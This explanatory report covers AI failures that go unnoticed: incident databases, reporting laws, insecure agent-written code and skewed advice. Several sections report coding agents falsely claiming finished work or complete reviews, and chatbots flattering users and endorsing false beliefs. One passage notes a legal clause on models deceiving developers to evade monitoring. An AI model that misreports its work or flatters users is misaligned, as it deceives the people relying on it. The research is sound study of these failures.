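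*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a database as a series of filters. The early filters resemble the steps in the noticing probability. After those, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. The biases at each filter multiply. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States, but to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, if no victim can afford to sue and no journalist takes an interest.

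The way databases gather their material also affects which failures they record. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it had received 5,866, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news automatically and sorts it with language models. It listed 9,218 incidents, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. Double counting may explain part of the difference, because the OECD's monitor groups articles only within a four-day window and can record later coverage of the same event as a new incident.

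A rising count of recorded incidents may mean that AI has become more harmful, that more people are using it, or that people have become more likely to report harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. They found twelve for 2025 and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

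Nine of the twelve described individual people or safety tests, so almost all of the increase seems to come from the other three. Those were composite reports, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The harm may have been just as common in 2024, before OpenAI published a number.

A sample like WildChat has faults, but researchers can use it to calculate a failure rate because it includes conversations that went well and failures that nobody mentioned. However, it has no information about what happened to users afterwards. Incident databases record harm but don't count the uses that caused none. Researchers therefore can't use either source to work out what share of harmful failures people notice.

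### What companies have to report

Mandatory reporting could alert authorities to some privately known failures. Existing rules are narrow, and not all of them will apply in December 2026.

| Rule | Who has to report | What triggers a report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | Probably not yet operative |
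| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | A serious incident | Applies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident, defined as in California | Takes effect in 2027 |

The entry for Article 73 reflects a recent amending law, which postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so it will probably require few if any reports before those dates.

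As Sidhu and colleagues quote the Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, the deadline is two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise.

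The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice sets out how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties. It binds only its signatories, who have to identify and reduce systemic risks, partly by reporting incidents. The code names four areas of particular concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It also calls for monitoring after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the code nor the AI Act's own monitoring rules give a method for analysing the data.

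SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident, three of which require harm. These are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have fifteen days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

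Few of the failures described so far would reach a regulator under these rules. A missed case of sepsis could lead to a death and so meet the European definition, but the hospital would first have to connect the death with the missing alert. The Arkansas algorithm might also have qualified, since it left people without care, but neither the agency nor the vendor knew about the error. A duty to report can overcome a company's reluctance to disclose failures, but it can do little about those the company has not noticed.

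The reports may not help outsiders either. Mengesha and colleagues write that European reports will go to different bodies with no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the American laws don't require public disclosure. As of May 2026, they had found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting designed for AI incidents.

### Ten incidents against the reporting rules

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) asked whether rules of this kind would pick out the incidents that matter. They wrote eight criteria of their own, drawing on AI law and on reporting systems in finance, public health and other fields. An assessor asks, among other things, whether AI helped cause the incident, whether it shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders. The result is "escalate" if the incident needs international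 coordination, "alert" if governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" otherwise.

They then worked through ten incidents and varied the facts to see when the result would change. Five came out as "escalate", including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and the mass production of sexualised images with the image generator in xAI's chatbot, Grok. Two came out as "alert", including an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, from which researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes.

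The other three were discarded. In one of them, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The criteria excluded this case because AI had not caused the shooting, but had only offered a chance to detect the danger. Criteria that require AI to have caused the harm therefore leave out cases in which an AI system flags a danger and no one acts on the warning.

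The test covered only ten incidents, and other assessors might have judged them differently. Somebody had already noticed every one of these incidents, so the test doesn't cover failures that nobody has found. The account of severity is also inconsistent. Gomez and colleagues write that the Grok images and a case of psychological harm from chatbots passed the severity test once the assessors considered all the victims together, but also that neither reached the required level in any single category of harm. The paper's analysis of the laws is more useful, and identifies four patterns that lead to under-detection.

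Some reporting triggers wait for confirmed harm even when the dangerous event comes earlier. If an intruder steals a model's weights, the developer may notice at once, but under SB 53 the theft alone does not trigger a report. Any injury will happen later and somewhere else, where the developer can't see it and the people who can don't know about the theft. International health rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring countries to report even a single case. Of the triggers that Gomez and colleagues examined, only SB 53's clause on deceptive models clearly requires a report without waiting for harm.

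The laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok's image generator was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. An assessor might score any one of them as moderately severe, although together they are a severe harm. European rules for banks and other financial firms deal with this by requiring a firm to add up computer incidents that have the same root cause. Adding up complaints from many people is harder when the complaints aren't in a common database, and it also raises statistical problems.

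Other thresholds are hard to apply. To decide whether a system has infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, a developer must work out which obligations are relevant, what would infringe each one and what trace an infringement would leave in its data. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is precise (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage), but it is so high that a breach harming 10,000 people could fall below it. Gomez and colleagues prefer the financial rules, which use several moderate thresholds, such as a disruption that lasts more than 24 hours or affects more than 100,000 clients.

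For silent harms, the most serious mismatch is that rules written for events don't fit harms that have no event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. Because this condition is always present, an alarm triggered by its existence would never stop, and people would learn to ignore it. Without that trigger, nobody would ever report the condition. The estimate also doesn't show that the chatbot caused the risk factors that appear in users' conversations.

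Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from finance, where firms expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would agree on common categories of harm, measure them continuously and report any abnormal change in rate, severity or distribution. Current figures are too patchy for this. OpenAI counts risk factors for psychosis and mania, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", and both have published figures only occasionally. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than one in 1,000, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

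A tolerance would catch a rise like that one if the company was measuring the right thing. It would be less useful against a harm that was already present when measurement began, because it responds only to change and the baseline would already include that harm. A regulator would then have to decide how much of the harm is acceptable.

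## Code and completed tasks that look right but are wrong

Researchers can rerun a program on new inputs or attack it. They can also compare an AI agent's account of its work with a log of what it did (an agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision). This lets them count failures that no user has noticed, which they cannot do with incident databases.

### Why some errors announce themselves

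A program crashes when it tries something impossible, such as opening a file that doesn't exist. A test fails when the program's answer differs from the one a programmer specified. Many errors cause neither a crash nor a failed test. If a web page lacks a permission check, it still works for everyone entitled to see it, and the fault has no effect until someone else tries to open it. If a program passes a distance in miles to a calculation that expects kilometres, the calculation still runs but gives a wrong answer.

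Programs can also turn a loud error into a silent one by replacing missing data with a plausible value. In this invented example, a company asks a coding agent for a function that converts expense claims into pounds:

```python
RATES = {"USD": 0.75, "EUR": 0.85}

def to_pounds(amount, currency):
    return amount * RATES.get(currency, 1.0)
```

The last line looks up the exchange rate and uses 1.0 if the currency isn't in the list. That is right for claims already in pounds, but the function also treats claims in any other missing currency as if they were in pounds.

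| Claim | Correct payment (invented rates) | Function's result | Covered by a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 US dollars | £75 | £75 | Yes |
| 100 euros | £85 | £85 | Yes |
| 100 pounds | £100 | £100 | Yes |
| 100 Canadian dollars | £55 | £100 | No |
| 10,000 yen | £50 | £10,000 | No |

All three tests pass. Someone in accounts would probably query a 10,000-yen lunch entered as £10,000, but a C$100 claim entered as £100 looks normal, and the employee who gains £45 has little reason to complain. If the agent had listed pounds at a rate of 1.0 and left out the default rate, the function would have stopped with an error at the first Canadian claim.

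### Security flaws in working code

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes an early experiment by Perry and colleagues in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to think their code was secure. More recent studies often test agents that write code on their own, so they measure security flaws but not anyone's confidence in the code. The review reports that in one such test, BaxBench, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

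Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks. There were three tasks per vulnerability: filling in a missing function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do but did not mention security. One set of hidden tests checked whether the code worked, and another checked whether it withstood attacks.

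The six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and withstood the attacks, at only 25.1% of tasks. The other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%.

In one task, agents had to write a service that imports uploaded files in YAML, a text format for data. An agent running the model Kimi K3 used the standard YAML reader with its default settings, which let an uploaded file control what kinds of program object the server created, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The agent wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug it found along the way. Its code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same reader and passed both sets.

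The agents did best when ordinary careful programming was enough to prevent the security flaw. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts produced working, secure code when the risk was a memory error, compared with 18.3% when it was a missing access control and 0.7% when it was the exposure of private information. Good programmers check memory bounds out of habit, but they can't tell from the code alone which customer may see which record.

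Wu and colleagues chose places where a vulnerability was known to be possible, and favoured difficult ones, so these percentages don't measure the rate of flaws in ordinary AI-written code. Two earlier benchmarks built around security risks gave similar results. In *SecureVibeBench* (2025), the best agent wrote correct and secure code in 23.8% of 105 tasks, and *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70% of the agent-written code that worked.

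For code in everyday use, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 code files on GitHub whose authors had credited an AI tool. At least one detectable weakness appeared in 12.1% of them, and the rates were highest for Python files. This figure is closer to a base rate, but it leaves out weaknesses the analysis could not detect. Neither the 12.1% nor the benchmark results compare AI with human programmers on the same work.

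An unnoticed flaw can also lead agents to write more flawed code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents' new code can be far less secure when the surrounding code is insecure.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Automated tests are the usual way to decide whether an agent has solved a programming problem. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests for each. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked whether the people who maintain such projects would accept the solutions that pass. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code, and METR is a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do.)

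Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know which changes were AI-written. They would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR scaled the AI results against that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

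Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Human developers can usually revise their work after reviewers' comments, whereas the agents had one attempt. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion rejected may be different for current models.

Stronger tests give a better estimate of how many accepted solutions produce wrong results. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a project called SWE-ABS, which added tests to the benchmark and rejected 19.78% of the passing solutions from the top 30 agents. The added tests may be too strict, because SWE-ABS derived them from the official fix and some check details that were not required in the original problem report.

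Shen and colleagues examined 90 solutions to problems in Django, a web framework, and classed 55 as wrong. For 32 of the 55, the problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. If that proportion held across the benchmark, the share of passing solutions that are clearly wrong would be closer to 8% than 20%. That is much lower than the half that METR reported, but these solutions matter most for silent harm because their wrong results may reach customers after every test has passed, whereas clumsy code is visible to a reviewer.

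### Work that agents report as done

People who hand a long task to an agent often read only its final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports, drawn from a random sample of real sessions between developers and agents, against the records of the work. It found that 162 of them (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or that the records did not support, and 57 of these contained three or more such claims.

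Yang and colleagues studied cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted the problem. Of 339 such claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another said that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version. A quick check would have supported either report, because the tests had passed and the old version was healthy.

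Users had noticed every problem in this second set, so false claims that go unnoticed may be of different kinds. Some unfaithful claims are also minor, as when one agent reported that a project had 14 pending tasks when it had 10.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents admit to leaving work unfinished. They asked agents running 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the logs showed even one distinctive line from it.

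| What happened | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It missed some files and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| It missed some files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It missed some files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

More than half of the runs therefore ended with a misleading report. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

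Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones. The 37% from real sessions is therefore a better guide to everyday use, although it covers all unfaithful claims, not just false claims of completion.

Using more agents did not solve the problem. In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues told some agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. With delegation, the agents opened every file more often, but they still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews, depending on the model.

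### A training bug that left the curves looking normal

The software that trains AI models can also look right and be wrong. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in the training library TRL. The details of the bug explain why nobody saw it in the training results.

The bug affected a method that rewards a model for good answers while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from an earlier version, called the reference model. To calculate the penalty, the software needs a weight for each token:

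rₜ = (probability of token t under the model in training) / (probability of token t under the reference model)

The faulty setting used the average of these weights instead. Suppose a passage has two tokens with weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The average is 1, so the first token counts twice as much as it should and the second only two thirds as much. This distorts the gradients, which determine how each training step changes the model.

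Bajaj writes that the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, fell normally and that rewards rose as expected. The software had calculated the loss wrongly, so the falling curve showed only that it was reducing that incorrect number.

The specification of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, revealed the error. An ordinary test could also have caught it, but only if the tokens in the test passage had different weights. When all the weights are the same, the average equals each weight, and the faulty code gives the correct answer.

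Only training runs that used the setting were affected, and nobody knows how many there were. Anyone who ran one would still have got a working model, with no correctly trained copy to compare it with.

### What revert rates show

If AI-written code contained many more hidden defects, one might expect developers to revert (undo) more of it. Companies can count reverts easily.

The best evidence comes from a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly.

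This counts against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. A revert happens only when somebody notices a defect, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. The revert rate is therefore the rate of defects multiplied by the chance that a defect leads to a revert.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are defective and developers revert 20 of them, a revert rate of 2%. If the number of defective changes doubles to 100 and developers still revert only 20, the revert rate stays at 2%, but the number of unreverted defective changes rises from 30 to 80.

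People at this company reviewed code less closely. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The study did not measure whether the AI reviewers caught as many defects as the people they replaced.

He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. They could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired new AI-written code or old mistakes that developers finally had time for. However, in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This is mildly reassuring, but it misses defects that take longer than two weeks to surface, such as a security hole that no intruder has tried.

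The decline in human review may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations and found that humans typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap.

### Whether checking can keep up

Tests, reviewers and AI checkers are improving as well, and some improvements take little effort. Wu and colleagues reran their security tasks with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The share of results that both worked and were secure rose by between 15.6 and 21.5 percentage points for three of the four models, reaching 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It rose by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

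Software can also check agents' reports. When Yang and colleagues simply asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a report, it found 59.71% of them. A detector that guided the same model with a list of common kinds of false claim found 86.98%, and about nine in ten of its alarms were correct. The detector needs a full record of what the agent did, so it would be of little use to a customer who receives only the finished product.

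The evidence on AI code reviewers is less encouraging. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review the 90 Django solutions, all of which had passed the benchmark's original tests. Each model was run at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

| Model | Wrong solutions accepted at low effort | Wrong solutions accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
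| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The 810 reviews cost about four cents each on average, and the models rejected correct solutions in only about 9% of cases. A reviewer that stops half of the wrong solutions is well worth having at that price, but even the best setting let 45% of them through. The benefit of extra effort is also uncertain. When Shen and colleagues left out the 32 solutions whose labels were open to dispute, the benefit was no longer statistically clear for any model. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI review, though their finding that no setting is a strong safeguard does not favor their product.

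To reduce the number of hidden errors, checking also has to improve faster than output grows. If a company doubles its code output and the proportion of errors stays the same, it has to halve the share of errors that slip through just to keep that number constant. With high effort, the share of wrong solutions that Opus accepted fell by only a third.

Some flaws remain after all of these improvements because nobody has said what the code should do. In the rerun with the security reminder, the agents still almost never prevented private information from being exposed. A general request for security does not specify which data to withhold, and an AI reviewer with the same instructions would have the same problem. Someone who knows the business has to state the rule, for example that customers may see only their own records. A programmer can then write a test that logs in as one customer and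 tries to open another's records.

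## Skewed advice and decisions that the affected person cannot see

A programmer who suspects a hidden error can rerun the program on different inputs, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice or applies for a job usually gets one answer and never learns what an unbiased system would have produced. Without that comparison, a person can read a skewed answer carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

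### Five per cent less

In an invented example, a careers chatbot tells people what salary to ask for. It gives women figures 5% lower than it gives men with the same job and experience.

| Who asks | What the chatbot advises | What an unbiased system would advise |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with three years' experience | £38,000 | £40,000 |
| A man with three years' experience | £40,000 | £40,000 |
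| A woman with six years' experience | £45,600 | £48,000 |
| A man with six years' experience | £48,000 | £48,000 |

Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to ask for a salary of £38,000. If she checks the figure against job adverts, she will find that it is ordinary for the work. She asks for it, gets the job and may recommend the chatbot to a friend. If the employer would have paid £40,000, she loses £2,000 a year and nobody sees the loss.

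Two users who compared their advice would probably not discover the pattern either. Users also differ in city, employer and skills, so the advice varies within each group. Suppose the figures average £40,000 for men and £38,000 for women, and follow a bell curve in each group with a standard deviation of £4,000. A randomly chosen woman would then have received a higher figure than a randomly chosen man about 36% of the time. An investigator would need figures from about 63 women and 63 men to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The company has far more figures than that, but it can compare the two groups only if it knows which users are women.

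When an AI gives a user a wrong salary figure, she sees the figure but doesn't respond to the failure, because she has no reason to think the figure is wrong. She could at least check it against job adverts, but she has no similar way to check advice about a quarrel with her sister.

### Flattery that users rate highly

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models for sycophancy. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Because the test included only posts with that verdict, the gap between models and people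 is probably wider here than it would be for a typical dispute. But the models also endorsed users' actions much more often than people did on general advice questions.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the hidden instructions. They told one group's chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other group's to treat them as the opposite.

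After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people who had read support rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. These participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

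Participants rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that judged its chatbot by these ratings would conclude that the agreeable version was better. Each participant saw only one version, and many described it as "objective" or "fair". According to the 2025 paper, these descriptions were about equally common for the two versions.

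In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told half of the participants that a person had written the AI's reply. Participants who believed it came from an AI thought less of it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

No group in the experiments received neutral advice. The 25% is the difference between people whose adviser was told to approve and people whose adviser was told to disapprove, so it doesn't show how far flattery moves people from the view they would have held after fair advice. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and the critical chatbot may have led some blameless people to doubt themselves. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because the forum's verdict provides a rough standard. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and report that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

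### Opinions that shift while people write

A writing assistant can influence people by finishing their sentences, which is harder to question than an opinion stated by a chatbot that takes their side. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an assistant whose suggestions were slanted towards one side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the bias.

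The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, said this surprised the team because similar warnings do protect people against misinformation.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why the shift is hard to notice. In the study, 19 people wrote with an opinionated assistant, then watched replays of their sessions and described what they had been thinking. They had moved from searching their own memories for ideas to judging and expanding the assistant's ideas. Someone who writes this way never produces an unassisted version to compare with the finished text.

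Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI model then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

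About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the opinions in the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and the writers 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme, but even with both versions in front of them, they could not see how strangers would read each one.

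In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a warning that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Those writers edited no more than the others and were just as likely to prefer the AI version. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the preference. That conclusion may be premature, because a writer who believed this general warning still could not tell whether it applied to the paragraph on the screen.

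It is also debatable how much of this is harmful. Röttger and colleagues measured distortion against the writer's own paragraph, which may itself have stated the writer's view poorly. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better, and some were presumably right. The shift is more worrying in aggregate because the AI versions made different writers seem more alike.

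The study used Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and on nearly every measure all three shifted readers' impressions in the same direction. A user who compared one chatbot's draft with another's would not have discovered the problem, and might have been reassured by their agreement.

### False beliefs and regretted messages

These experiments show that skewed advice can influence people, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study of "disempowerment potential", looked for such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The term covers three risks: that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user will hand moral judgements over to the AI, and that the user will let it decide or carry out actions that depend on personal values. Claude models sorted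 the conversations so that researchers would not have to read private exchanges.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Most often, Claude had endorsed something the user already believed, such as a theory that relatives and colleagues were spying on them, and it rarely made something up outright. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

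The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or cancelling subscriptions. In another 0.018%, users had acted in a way that did not fit their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. One complained that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

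User ratings suggest which of these harms people recognise. Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs up than average, while those in which users had acted against their values received a much lower share. The lower share is partly a product of the method, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret. The result for false beliefs is more informative, and it means that thumbs down ratings are a poor way for a company to find such cases.

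However, the labelling model had only the conversation as evidence, so it may sometimes have labelled a true belief as false. For example, a person who says an ex-partner is stalking them may be right. Gomez and colleagues want companies to monitor changes like the rise during 2025, but that rise also comes from the rated set, so Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the conversations became riskier or whether different people began leaving ratings.

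### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. The episode is the best-known case of users noticing this kind of failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew at each stage.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

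Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, and a comparison with other users' reactions suggested that they liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who chatted with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions and released the update.

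The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Meanwhile, users had complained in public. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some tested the model deliberately. One pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

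The first fix came three days after the first release, a short detection lag for a failure that had passed every formal test. Detection was quick partly because the change was large and sudden, so regular users could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used the week before. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million, so even if only a tiny proportion complained, that was a lot of people. They could also post screenshots, and the flattery was often absurd enough for strangers to recognise.

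Users would probably have gone much longer than three days without noticing a milder version. The metrics from the small trial before release did not reveal the problem even at full strength. With a weaker effect, fewer people would have complained, and their complaints would have been harder to distinguish from the usual ones about a chatbot's tone. If OpenAI had introduced the same change in small steps over a year, users would have had no clear earlier version to compare it with.

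GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the update, though more mildly. The supportive replies in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes came from a version dated November 2024, five months earlier. That version told people they were in the right when the forum had said they were wrong, and its replies changed readers' judgements. OpenAI writes that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

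After the episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user ratings were good. These tests could catch milder sycophancy even if no users complained, because they measure it directly.

### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

A person affected by an automated decision may not even have an answer to examine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% for its extra-care programme. Patients below that threshold received no refusal and may never have heard of the programme.

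The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

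The vendor could have checked the software's predictions against patients' actual costs and still missed this bias, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The mistake was using cost as a measure of health, and it showed only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with how ill the patients were. They could do this because they had the scores, medical records and race of nearly 50,000 patients, which no patient or doctor had. When they told the manufacturer, it confirmed the result on its own data, and a revised version that also took account of health reduced the bias by 84%.

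### What a rejected applicant can find out

Rejected job applicants know they were turned down, but they rarely know why. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

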